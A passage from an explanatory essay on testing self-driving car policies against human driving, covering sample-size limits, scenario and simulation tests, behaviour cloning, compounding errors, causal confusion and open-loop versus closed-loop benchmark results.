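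The samples have to be independent, and the 1.2 billion decisions in a million miles provide far fewer independent samples than that, because a car's situation hardly changes in a tenth of a second. If moments a minute apart are independent enough, collecting a billion samples takes 500 million miles at 30 miles per hour. The comparison takes over a billion miles of driving by the policy and as many by people. The half-million scenes in the Waymo dataset would be too few by a factor of more than 4,000, even if each counted as a full sample.

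A policy that passes could still differ from people in nearly 1 percent of its behaviour, and the test puts no limits on what it does there. As with the ten-mile trips, that tolerance is far too loose to rule out a much higher crash rate. Human drivers have a police-reported crash in about one minute in a million. To bring ε down to that level, the engineer would need 10¹⁷ samples, equivalent to about 15,000 years of all driving in the US. Directly ruling out a higher rate of police-reported crashes takes only 1.6 million miles without one. Checking for a particular kind of harm, chosen in advance, therefore takes far less driving than checking that nothing is different.

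These sample sizes might be too high, because they have to be enough for even the most awkward distributions. Real driving uses only a small fraction of the ten billion combinations (nobody brakes hard while parked, for instance), so the tester may need far fewer samples. But the sizes are too low in another respect, because the test only has to accept a policy that drives identically to people, and no real policy will. Chan and colleagues cite a result that, for a fixed tolerance, the number of samples needed to reliably accept a policy that is merely close grows as n/log n. An eleventh feature would then multiply the requirement by about nine, instead of less than five. The test also misses differences within a bin. If speed bins are 10 km/h wide, a car that creeps through a crossing at 2 km/h looks the same as one that goes through at 9 km/h.

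### Setting up the dangerous situations

Most miles are uneventful, so testers can save a lot of driving by setting up eventful situations themselves. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a two-part assessment for outside testers who can't inspect the car's internal workings. The first part, the *Behavioral Competency Test*, resembles a driving test. An earlier version of the paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), called it the Driver Licensing Test. The second part, the *Driving Intelligence Test*, estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic.

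The first part of the test takes the car through set scenarios, such as another car cutting in front of it. The distance between the cars and the difference in their speeds define each cut-in. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset to see which combinations occur. They then graded possible test cases by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision, compared with how hard people braked in the recordings. They skipped trivial cases and those that require harder braking than any recorded driver managed. They ran 36 cut-ins three times each on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and it had no collisions.

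If the testers had drawn the 36 cases at random, the rule of three would only show that the system fails in at most 8 percent of such cut-ins. Liu and colleagues claim more by assuming that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. The harder the case, the smaller the range of cases they treat as similar. The assumption is reasonable if the car's braking changes smoothly with distance and speed, but testers can't check whether a neural network does this without running more cases. The results for Autoware give some reason for caution, because it had no collisions in 50 cases where a pedestrian crossed at a crosswalk but collided in 79 percent of 33 cases where one crossed elsewhere. The assessment treats these as separate skills, so the result does not contradict the assumption, though most human drivers would probably consider them closely related.

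Autoware passed 6 of 14 scenarios. The crash types these scenarios represent made up 63.3 percent of reported crashes in the local county, so even passing all fourteen would leave the types behind the other 36.7 percent untested. The cut-ins are also simpler than real ones, because the other car keeps a constant speed and never reacts. And a pass does not mean the car drives like a person. When following another car at a steady speed, Autoware was "ultra-conservative", the most cautious of five grades, in every case.

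Still, set scenarios are good at finding failures in ordinary driving, and these failures may be more common than people think. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90 percent of automated cars' crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand.

### Making danger common, then correcting for it

The Driving Intelligence Test is designed to find failures that nobody thought to list. Testers put the car in simulated traffic where other drivers behave dangerously much more often than they do in reality. Feng and colleagues took this approach in their 2023 work on dense reinforcement learning for safety validation. The testers then correct for the exaggeration by weighting each simulated drive by its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the test, a method called *importance sampling*.

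For example, suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one encounter in 10,000, and the testers make it happen in one in ten. In 10,000 simulated encounters, the car faces 1,000 dangerous cut-ins and crashes in 20 of them. The testers weight each crash by 1/1,000 because they made dangerous cut-ins 1,000 times more common, so the estimated crash rate is 0.02 per 10,000 encounters, or two per million. At the natural cut-in rate, they would have needed about 500,000 encounters to see one crash.

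The estimate is based on dangerous cut-ins happening in one encounter in 10,000. If they really happen in one in 1,000, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, and running the simulation for longer won't reveal the mistake. Weighting also can't account for events that the simulation leaves out, so if no simulated child ever runs out from behind a van, the estimated rate of hitting one is zero.

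Liu and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into the traffic model. Each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, and the researchers adjust the frequency of different human errors until the simulated mix of crashes resembles the real one. Their simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match is limited evidence that the simulation is realistic, because the researchers adjusted the model to match real crash frequencies. They had no real data on speeds, density or waiting times to compare with the simulated traffic.

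The model also assumes that each driver's next action depends only on the current situation. Like the policy that tosses a coin at every yellow light, it can therefore match human behaviour at each moment without matching it over a whole drive. And it is based on how people drive around other people, who may behave differently around an automated car that brakes unexpectedly.

The test chooses which manoeuvres to make more common by multiplying how likely each one is by how likely it is to cause a crash. It estimates the crash probability from a model of a human driver, not from the car under test. The test is therefore fair and efficient for a policy that can handle the situations human drivers can handle. If a policy has a weakness that human drivers lack, the test may add few of the situations that expose it, though ordinary simulated traffic can still produce them.

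For Autoware, the estimate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Even a tenfold error in the traffic model would not change the conclusion that the system is much worse than people. Testers could also have found that without any exaggeration, since 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would have produced about 30 crashes. Approving a car that is about as safe as people is much harder, because a twofold error in the traffic model can then reverse the verdict. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's.

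### The next version of the software

The simulated drives also revealed a fault that made Autoware stop unexpectedly at certain roundabouts. The developers fixed it after the researchers reported it, so the test results apply to an earlier version of the software.

With ordinary software, an engineer can often show that a change to one part leaves another part alone. Retraining a neural network may change any of its weights, so a policy that handles roundabouts better might handle pedestrians worse. The most cautious response is to restart the count of test miles after each update. Kalra and Paddock's fleet of a hundred cars covers about 1.8 million miles a month. With monthly updates, each version would drive barely enough to show that its rate of reported crashes is no higher than the human rate, and only if it had no reported crashes. Showing the same for deaths would take about 150 times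 as many miles.

Starting from zero after each update is probably too strict, because most updates change little and developers test them before release. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's post to a mailing list on system safety, describes work that revisits Kalra and Paddock's question by examining how much driving without failures adds to developers' existing confidence. Later work by the same group allows for changes to the car or its use.

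Suppose the developers believe there is a 1 percent chance that an update has raised the death rate to ten times the human rate, and that otherwise the rate is the same as for people. By Bayes' rule, about 23 million miles without a death would reduce that chance to 0.1 percent. This is far less than 272 million miles, but it depends heavily on the initial 1 percent, which the developers must get from something other than mileage. If the initial chance should have been 10 percent, the same 23 million miles would reduce it only to about 1 percent. For a black-box policy, the developers would have to base their initial estimate mainly on the scenario tests and simulations already described, with all their assumptions.

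### When there is no human answer to compare with

Every test also needs a way to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Software engineers call this an *oracle*, and the difficulty of finding one the *oracle problem*. The problem is small for collisions, since anyone can see that a car has hit something. But the oracle for "do what a human would do" has to be a human, and there is no record of what a human did in a new situation.

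New situations are common. The car that started braking half a second late at the yellow light was already in one, and the recording does not show what the human driver would have done from there. The engineer could look for another driver who was once in a similar position, but what counts as "similar" again depends on which features and bins somebody chooses. Describing the situation in more detail also leaves fewer matches.

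Liu and colleagues largely avoid the problem. They use recordings of human drivers to decide how hard each cut-in is, but the car passes if it avoids a collision. This works for safety but doesn't establish whether a person would have braked, swerved or sounded the horn. It also doesn't cover the worst emergencies. If avoiding a collision would take harder braking than any in the recordings, they class the case as infeasible and exclude it, even though hitting something at 20 km/h is much better than hitting it at 50.

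If there is no record of how people respond to a situation, an engineer can put drivers in a simulator and show it to them. But this is slow, and a few drivers are not enough to define what humans do. If thirty drivers all brake for a child behind a van, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 10 percent on the share of drivers who would swerve instead. So if the car swerves, the engineer can't tell whether one driver in ten would do the same or none would.

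## What recordings of human driving determine, and what they leave open

An engineer who can't write down what a human driver would do can specify it by example, by requiring the policy to do what people did in recordings of their driving. Checking a policy against the recordings is easy, but a car will rarely encounter exactly the same situations again, so the engineer also needs to know what a good match implies about how the policy will drive in new situations.

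### Fitting a policy to the recordings

Each moment in a recording pairs an observation oᵢ, which is what the sensors registered, with the action aᵢ that the human took. *Behaviour cloning* chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

This sum is the logarithm of the probability that the policy would have taken every recorded action, given each recorded observation in turn. Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024) train driving policies this way in *IGDrivSim*.

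A simpler method trains the network to output a single action, minimising the squared distance between that action and the human's. As with the crate in the road, this favours the average of people's choices, even if nobody chose it. If half of the drivers at the yellow light brake at 2.8 m/s² and the other half don't brake, the average is 1.4 m/s². A car that kept braking at that rate would cross the line at 35 km/h, just before the light turned red, and stop 34 metres past the line.

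The likelihood objective can avoid this if the network is able to represent both choices, because the sum is largest when the policy makes each choice as often as people do. Grislain and colleagues divide the possible actions into 256 bins and let the network assign a probability to each. If the network could only output the centre of a bell curve of fixed width, maximising the likelihood would be the same as minimising the squared error, and the car would again brake at 1.4 m/s².

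### How one mistake leads to others

A policy that fits the recordings well can drift away from human behaviour once it is driving. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the length of the task.

Suppose the policy's action differs from the human's in a fraction ε of decisions, measured in the situations that people encounter, and that a drive lasts T decisions. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the human would have done, so it faces the same situations. The chance that its first mistake comes at a given step is therefore at most its error rate at that step, and these rates add up to Tε over the drive. After the mistake, the car may be in a situation unlike any in the recordings, and every remaining decision could be wrong. That costs at most T bad steps, so the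 expected number is at most

Tε × T = T²ε

At ten decisions a second, a minute of driving contains 600 decisions. With ε = 0.0001, the chance of a mistake in that minute is at most 6 percent. If the mistake comes at the start and makes every later decision bad, the expected number of bad decisions is at most 0.06 × 600, or 36. If the mistake is equally likely to come at any point, it spoils half the minute on average, and the expected number is about 18. If mistakes didn't affect later decisions, it would be 0.06. For drives longer than 10,000 decisions, or about 17 minutes, the worst-case bound exceeds the number of decisions and so guarantees nothing.

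The result assumes that the human always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the penalty for any step is at most one. It describes the worst case, but some problems come close to it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a problem in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous output. One slip makes all later outputs wrong until a second slip reverses it. With the numbers above, the formula they quote gives about 17 wrong outputs out of 600.

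Driving is usually more forgiving, since a driver who drifts towards the edge of the lane can steer back. Ross and colleagues prove that if a human who took over after any single mistake would incur at most u extra bad steps, the expected total is at most uTε. If a human could always recover within a second, u would be 10 and the total for the minute would be 0.6. But the ε in this formula is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, which can't be measured from recordings of people.

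### Asking the human again

Ross and colleagues' method, *Dataset Aggregation* (DAgger), collects the missing answers from the human driver. The developers first train a policy on the human's driving. They then let the policy drive, and the human supplies the action they would have taken in each situation it reaches. The developers add these answers to the data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat.

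After enough rounds, at least one of the policies makes nearly as few mistakes in the situations its own driving leads to as the best available policy makes on all the collected data. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to T. The basic proof assumes unlimited driving in each round and a strongly convex training objective, which neural networks generally lack.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space. When they trained only on laps driven by a person, adding more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each about one lap long, the kart never fell off.

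*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method. DAgger partly solves the oracle problem, since a person can say what to do in situations that were never recorded. But on a public road, the policy would have to get into trouble before anyone could show it how to recover. The actions people recommend while the software is steering may also differ from what they would do if they were driving.

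### When long drives are no harder to imitate

The worst case may be less of a problem than it appears. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses behaviour cloning with the likelihood objective. It considers the probability p that the policy departs from the human anywhere in a drive, instead of the error rate per decision. This probability is the same whether the human drives and the engineer checks what the policy would have done, or the policy drives and the engineer checks what the human would have done, because both face the same situations until the first departure. A departure can spoil at most all T steps of the drive, so the expected number of bad steps is at most Tp.

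The remaining question is how small p gets. If the developers choose among N possible policies using n recorded drives, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≤ 8 ln(N/δ) / n

The length of the drive does not appear in this formula, so the expected number of bad steps grows in proportion to T, not T².

This result has three main assumptions: the human always acts the same way in the same situation, one of the N policies matches the human exactly, and the policy uses the same parameters at every step. The last is almost always true in practice. Under these assumptions, Foster and colleagues show that no method that asks the human what to do, including DAgger, can do better in general.

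The first two assumptions are doubtful for driving. Drivers do not all act alike at a yellow light, and Foster and colleagues prove that when behaviour varies in this way, the number of recorded drives needed can again grow with T², whatever the method. The growth is slower if no single action has large consequences. If no available policy matches the human, the error can also grow with T² again. For example, if even the best network errs in one decision in 10,000, the bound for a minute of driving is again roughly 36 bad steps.

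The formula is also too loose to certify a real network. If each of the 650,000 parameters in Cornelisse and colleagues' policy takes 16 bits, ln N is about 7.2 million, and the bound on p falls below 1 only after 58 million recorded drives. Networks usually learn from far fewer examples than this bound requires, but any guarantee about them then needs a different argument.

Foster and colleagues' experiments support the theory. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, imitators lost no more performance when the task was longer. However, each expert was a neural network and its imitator had the same architecture, so a perfect match was certainly possible, which nobody can ensure when the expert is a human driver.

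### Steering and braking are continuous

Counting departures makes sense for pressing a button in a game, but less sense for steering or braking. A policy that brakes at 2.79 m/s² where the human brakes at 2.80 has departed from the human, and small departures like this will occur at nearly every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a learner's errors can shrink towards zero as data accumulates while it still almost never matches the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues' bound is then useless, and the engineer has to hope that small errors don't grow into large ones.

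Recordings of human driving may not determine how a policy should correct its errors, as a simplified version of an example by Simchowitz and colleagues illustrates. Suppose a car is offset by a distance x from where the human would be, and that without correction the offset grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step. In one world the car stays on the same side, and in the other it switches sides at each step. The policy corrects by adding kx, so each step multiplies the offset by k + 1.1 in the first world and k − 1.1 in the second. No value of k makes both factors smaller than 1 in size. Setting k to −1.1 removes the error in one step in the first world but more than doubles it at each step in the second. Setting k to 0 lets the error grow by a tenth at each step in both, so one centimetre becomes more than a metre after 50 steps, or five seconds. The human knows which world it is and always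 stays at x = 0, so the recordings never show which correction is right.

The paper's main theorem is more surprising because it concerns systems where disturbances would die out if nobody steered. The learner still fails because it must copy the human in the recorded situations, and any sufficiently simple policy that does so destabilises one of two systems that look identical in the recordings. When the policy drives, its error over T steps can then be about 1.05^T times its error on the recordings, up to a ceiling. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.0001 would grow to 1 after 189 steps. If disturbances can grow on their own, the factor can be 2^T for any method that learns only from recordings, and the same growth would take 14 steps.

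When Simchowitz and colleagues trained an ordinary behaviour-cloning policy on such a system, its error on held-out recordings fell during training while its error in closed loop rose. An engineer who looked only at the recordings would have thought the policy was improving.

These theorems prove that such systems exist, but they don't show that a car on a road is one. They assume that the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions, whereas engineers know quite well how a car responds to steering, though less about how other drivers respond to the car. The 1.05^T result also requires a smooth policy without memory, whose randomness, if any, is the same everywhere. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that behaviour cloning's error grows only in proportion to T if the recordings are spread out enough around the human's usual path and the human's corrections keep the system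 stable. Everyday lane keeping may well meet these conditions, because people constantly drift a little and correct, but emergencies probably don't, because there are few recordings of them.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies for compounding error. One deliberately adds variation to the demonstrations, and the other, *action chunking*, has the policy carry out several actions before it uses a new observation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that predicting the human's actions from past states reduces this error, and finds the same reduction for a policy that acts on delayed observations. In traffic, both chunking and delayed observations make the car slower to react. A policy that commits to eight actions at ten per second drives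 for 0.8 seconds without reacting, which is 11 metres at 50 km/h.

### Situations missing from the recordings

If two policies behave identically in every recorded situation, the recordings are equally likely under both, whatever the policies do elsewhere. Suppose two policies differ only when a child runs out from behind a van, where one brakes and the other accelerates. If the recordings contain no such event, both policies score the same on the behaviour cloning objective.

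When the child appears, the trained network's response will depend on assumptions built into the learning method, such as the form of the network, its initial weights, and any tendency to respond similarly to similar observations. The network may treat the child like a pedestrian at a crossing or like a plastic bag blowing across the road, and both responses are consistent with the recordings.

Even large datasets miss rare situations. Many scenes in the Waymo dataset overlap, and Grislain and colleagues put the total at just over 570 hours of driving. If those hours were a random sample, a situation that arises once in 10,000 hours would have a 94 percent chance of not appearing. However, the dataset favours scenes where road users interact, which makes some rare situations more likely to appear but also changes how often everything else appears in the data.

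A single example may not help much either. At ten decisions a second, 570 hours contain about 20 million decisions, and a three-second emergency accounts for 30 of them. Suppose a policy gives each of the human's actions in that emergency a probability of 0.01, when a good policy would give each 0.9. Giving every other recorded action about seven parts in a million more probability would make up for the lost likelihood. Training would therefore favour a tiny improvement in ordinary driving over getting the emergency right, unless the developers give the emergency more weight.

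Asking the human helps only if the policy reaches the situation being asked about. In another of Ross and colleagues' experiments, a program learned to play the video game Super Mario Bros. from an expert that always jumped well before an obstacle. The program often got stuck against obstacles because the expert had never been in that position. DAgger fixed this because the program got stuck often enough to collect the expert's answers for that position.

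DAgger would not have worked for a situation that neither the expert nor the learner reaches. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with one such situation, where the expert's action would reveal which of two possible experts the learner is copying. A learner that goes there on purpose can identify the expert quickly, but DAgger never deliberately explores, so it does not benefit. For the child behind the van, developers would have to stage the situation, in simulation or with a dummy.

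### What the driver noticed and the sensors missed

Human drivers and automated cars also perceive different things. A driver may hear a horn that a car without microphones can't detect, while the car's sensors may cover the driver's blind spot. Grislain and colleagues call the resulting problem the *imitation gap*. In their example, a car learns from recordings made in clear weather and then drives in fog. The recorded drivers went fast because they could see the road ahead. The car should slow down, but the recordings don't show anyone doing so.

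Collecting more data doesn't help if the sensors miss what the driver is responding to. Suppose that, in one of every hundred moments that look the same in the recordings, the driver hears a siren and pulls over. The policy that maximises the likelihood of this data pulls over at random one time in a hundred. It matches human driving perfectly on everything the recordings contain, but it fails to pull over for 99 percent of sirens.

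Grislain and colleagues first demonstrated the problem in a 13-by-13 maze. The expert could always see the goal, while the imitator saw only its immediate surroundings. The expert went straight to the goal every time, so the imitator never learned to search for it. When both had the same view, whether full or limited, behaviour cloning soon learned the best possible behaviour.

Their benchmark, IGDrivSim, applies the same idea to driving. It uses a simulator built on the Waymo dataset and limits what the policy can observe. In some versions, the policy sees only a circle or a cone around the car. In others, its estimate of its own position has a random error of typically three metres, or other vehicles disappear from view 70 percent of the time. The researchers trained policies on 152,808 scenes in which the car's path crossed another road user's, and tested them on 44,097 others. For each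 kind of view, they compared plain behaviour cloning with a version that added a small penalty for colliding or leaving the road.

| What the policy observes | Scenes with a collision, cloning only | With penalties | Scenes where it leaves the road, cloning only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 22.2% | 21.2% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| A circle of 6 metres | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
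| A circle of 4 metres | 24.3% | 24.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| A cone of 4 metres | 25.2% | 24.7% | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| Own position uncertain | 22.3% | 20.9% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| Vehicles often hidden | 23.0% | 21.7% | 8.0% | 6.9% |

The penalties mostly helped, although some of the differences are not statistically significant. Grislain and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the imitation gap, because penalties can produce behaviour that no human demonstrated. For example, a policy with a limited view learned to brake hard when something came into sight.

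The driving results are weaker evidence than the maze, however. Penalties also helped the policy that observed everything recorded. The researchers point out that even this policy lacks human perceptions such as sound, but the penalties may also have corrected compounding errors, because the policy learned from them while it was driving, whereas plain cloning used only recorded situations. A policy that sees only four metres ahead, a distance a car covers in 0.3 seconds at 50 km/h, collides in only three percentage points more scenes than one that sees everything, so most of the collisions probably have other causes, such as surrounding traffic that can't react.

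The results for the cone still suggest that a car with poor sensors may have to drive less like a human to drive safely. Penalties reduced the cone policy's time in collision from 5.7 to 3.7 percent, but also took it further from the recorded human paths. In the other cases, the policy with penalties generally stayed at least as close to the human path as plain cloning did.

Grislain and colleagues cite earlier work showing that closing an imitation gap always requires some information about the desired behaviour beyond the demonstrations. The penalties provide a little of this information. Determining the desired behaviour in situations missing from the recordings also requires information beyond the demonstrations.

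Recordings can specify how a car should drive in situations near those they contain, but what counts as near depends on the learner's assumptions. If an engineer gives two suppliers the same recordings and asks each for a policy that matches them, both could succeed and still deliver cars that respond differently to a child behind a van. Fixing the sensors, the form of the network and the training objective would make the cars more alike, but wouldn't ensure that they respond correctly. An engineer who wants both cars to brake for the child has to include that in the requirement.

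## Experiments with policies trained to drive like people

In theory, a policy can closely match recordings of human driving and still drive badly. Researchers who trained such policies found this in practice too, and most of them ended up adding something that the recordings did not contain.

### ChauffeurNet and the parked car

One of the first large experiments came from the self-driving company Waymo. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on recordings of expert drivers, leaving out motorways and long periods when the car stood still. They report 30 million examples in their summary and about 26 million, or roughly 60 days of driving, in their description of the data.

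The network's task was easier than driving from camera images, because a separate perception system gave it a view from above that showed the road, the traffic lights, the intended route, other road users and the car's recent positions. The network predicted where the car should be over the next two seconds, and a controller computed the steering and acceleration.

In simulation, a policy trained only to imitate the drivers handled stop signs, red lights and lane keeping. But in 20 versions of a scenario where a parked car partly blocked the road, it hit the parked car about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it. In another 20 scenarios, the car started off-centre and at an angle on the approach to a bend, and the policy never recovered.

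Bansal and colleagues first tried to fix this by altering the recordings. They moved the car up to half a metre from where the human had been, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back to the human's route. The network could then learn to recover from errors the drivers had not made. The researchers deliberately kept the altered paths that hit other cars or left the road.

They also added *losses*, which are penalties that training tries to reduce. The collision loss divides the view from above into N points and computes

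(1/N) Σ B(x, y) O(x, y)

Here B(x, y) is how strongly the network predicts that its own car will cover the point (x, y), and O(x, y) is 1 if another road user is there and 0 otherwise. The loss is zero if the predicted path is clear and grows as the path overlaps more with other road users. A similar loss penalises leaving the road.

These losses are a specification that the researchers wrote themselves. The recordings contained no collisions, so the network could not learn from them that hitting a parked car is much worse than braking slightly late. The researchers therefore wrote a formula that penalises collisions and chose how much it would count in training. The formula is readable, unlike the network's weights, and it would penalise a path through a parked car even if a human had driven it.

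With the added losses, the car still crashed in about half of the parked-car scenarios, even when the researchers halved the weight on imitation. The crash rate fell to 10 percent (two of 20 scenarios) only when they switched off the losses for matching the human's position, heading and speed in a random half of the training examples. The other losses still applied to those examples, including one that penalised straying from the line of the human's path. Some of the 20 scenarios may have been impossible, because the car started too fast to steer around the obstacle. This version was not the best at handling a much slower car ahead. In two such scenarios, it tried to overtake and grazed the edge of the road.

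Bansal and colleagues used the final version to drive a real car, though they did not yet consider it fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

### Learning the wrong cause

Bansal and colleagues hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples, even when training the plain clone in these tests. Otherwise, they explain, a network may learn to stop at a stop sign only when the past positions show that the car is already slowing down. This works in recordings, where the human has begun to brake, but a network that has learned it never stops when it is driving, because no one has begun to brake.

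de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, studied this kind of failure more generally. In their main example, a camera shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy can predict the recorded braking very well by watching the light and ignoring pedestrians, but on the road it will brake only if it is already braking. If engineers cover the dashboard, the policy has to find the real reason for braking, so it drives better with less information.

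They point to an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V where the same thing seems to have happened. A policy that could see the car's past path predicted held-out recordings better than one that could not. But it drove little more than half as far and had 6.5 collisions on average, compared with 3.4 for the other policy. The collision counts varied a lot, so the exact ratio means little. The researchers also produced the effect deliberately in several simple games by showing the policy its own previous action.

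An engineer could find the true cause by switching the light on and seeing whether the driver brakes. De Haan and colleagues automate a version of this experiment. They train one network that can ignore any chosen set of inputs. They then choose which set to ignore by asking the expert about situations where versions of the network disagree, or by letting the versions drive and comparing the results. They report needing to ask the expert far fewer questions than DAgger does. Both methods need information that the recordings don't contain.

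Stationary cars cause a related problem. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds and then moves off. At ten decisions a second, the driver keeps the car still in 299 decisions out of 300. A policy that never moves a stationary car agrees with the driver on 99.7 percent of these decisions but never leaves the light.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, describe an *inertia problem* in which cloned policies stopped too often in simulation and had trouble starting again. The demonstrations came from a program with full knowledge of the simulated town, so bad human driving can't be the explanation. As a partial remedy, the researchers also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image, which helped it learn to use visual cues such as traffic lights.

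They also found that policies trained with the same method on the same recordings could perform quite differently, depending on the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Two suppliers could therefore deliver different cars even if their processes differed only in these random choices. Beyond a certain amount, extra demonstrations helped less and less and could even make driving worse in an unfamiliar town, probably because most of them repeated the same simple behaviour.

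Later researchers have looked for narrower remedies. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses policies that copy the previous action. Its method needs only recordings because the researchers already know which misleading clue to suppress. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people were looking. These are still recordings of people, but they contain information about why a person acted as well as what they did.

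### Matching the recording without driving well

A policy with one of these faults can score very well in an open-loop test. Bansal and colleagues compared predicted positions with the human driver's in 10,000 held-out examples, and the plain clone was more accurate than the final version of ChauffeurNet, even though it drove far worse.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found an even clearer case in nuScenes, a public dataset that many researchers used to compare planners. They built a planner that received only the car's speed, acceleration and rate of turning, and a navigation command such as "turn left", with no view of the road or anything on it. They compared it with versions of UniAD and VAD, two well-known camera-based planners, that also received the car's own motion.

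| Planner | Average distance from the human's path | Plans that hit another road user or obstacle | Plans that cross the edge of the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Own motion and command only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

The averages cover the next three seconds. The blind planner is the closest to human drivers and about as good as the others at avoiding collisions. Only the last measure, which Li and colleagues added, shows a clear disadvantage to not seeing the road. They also replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones, and its plans hardly got worse, partly because the car is driving straight in 73.9 percent of the data. The planner can also infer much of what the human driver will do from how the car is already moving, since a car that is slowing for a pedestrian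 will probably keep slowing.

A planner can also drive well but score badly on closeness to the human driver. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) describes a rule-based planner that keeps to the centre of the lane and scores lower because the human did not. A learned planner in the same scene starts to extrapolate its own errors after half a second and eventually leaves the road.

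Newer planners have not removed the discrepancy. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for seven planners. If closeness to the human predicted good driving, the planners with the smallest errors would have the highest closed-loop scores, and the rank correlation between error and score would be near −1. The paper reports −0.36, but the correlation calculated from its data is about −0.14. With so few planners, neither value is statistically distinguishable from zero. UniAD had the smallest error and the second-worst closed-loop score.

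Another open-loop measure predicted closed-loop driving much better. *NAVSIM* is a benchmark that gives the planner one recorded moment and scores its plan for the next four seconds on avoiding collisions, staying on the road, comfort and progress. For eight planners, the rank correlation between this score and closed-loop driving was 0.90. This better predictor does not measure how far the plan is from the human's path. Still, the planner SafeDrive ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly.

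All these comparisons are between different designs. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study which found that open-loop error and closed-loop failures fall together in a regular way within one family of networks as data and computing power increase. An engineer might therefore use open-loop scores to track successive versions of one network, but be much more careful about using them to choose between two suppliers.

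### Simple turns

In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested turning at junctions, a more basic skill than avoiding collisions. They collected 269 turns from three simulators that reconstruct real streets in realistic images, and ran six published driving models on them. Four of the models had NAVSIM scores close to a human driver's, and 86 to 95 percent of their planned turns passed a strict test in NAVSIM. When these four had to drive the turns, they passed only 9 to 68 percent, depending on the model and simulator, even though the rules were more lenient. Replays of the recorded human drives passed 88 to 100 percent.

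The car usually failed by leaving the road, hitting something beside it, stalling or missing the turn. It hit another vehicle in only one out of ten failures, so traffic was not the main difficulty. Most of the models handled straight roads far better than turns, because on straight roads they could correct small errors along the way.

The results show compounding error directly. When Gao and colleagues placed one of the models where the human had been inside a junction, it planned a path more than a metre from the human's in 2 to 3 percent of moments. When the model drove itself through junctions, it did so in 12 percent. The researchers also chose turns that three models normally passed and rotated the car by four degrees as it entered the junction. Each model then failed between a fifth and a third of the turns. Moving the car five centimetres sideways had almost no effect.

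They then did the reverse, slightly rotating the plans from failed turns to cancel the car's heading error. These corrections, with a median of under two degrees, rescued 36 of 71 turns. Rotating the plans by the same angles in random directions rescued only three. An average error this small would look harmless in an open-loop test, but it was enough to put a car off the road.

Closed-loop scores also have weaknesses. Most of the models had been developed or previously tested on one of the three simulators. On average, these models passed 64 percent of turns on that simulator but only 36 percent on the other two. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that such scores also depend on the details of the controller and the simulator. A pass rate in a simulator isn't a prediction of how often the car would fail in real traffic.

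### Rewarding the policy for arriving safely

Developers can also give the policy a goal and let it learn from its own driving, which is called *reinforcement learning*. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu and colleagues combined this with imitation, using more than 100,000 miles of urban driving and simple rewards for driving safely. Imitation alone did well in easy scenarios that the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest scenarios, the combination had over 38 percent fewer failures than imitation alone, a large improvement, although more than half of the failures may have remained.

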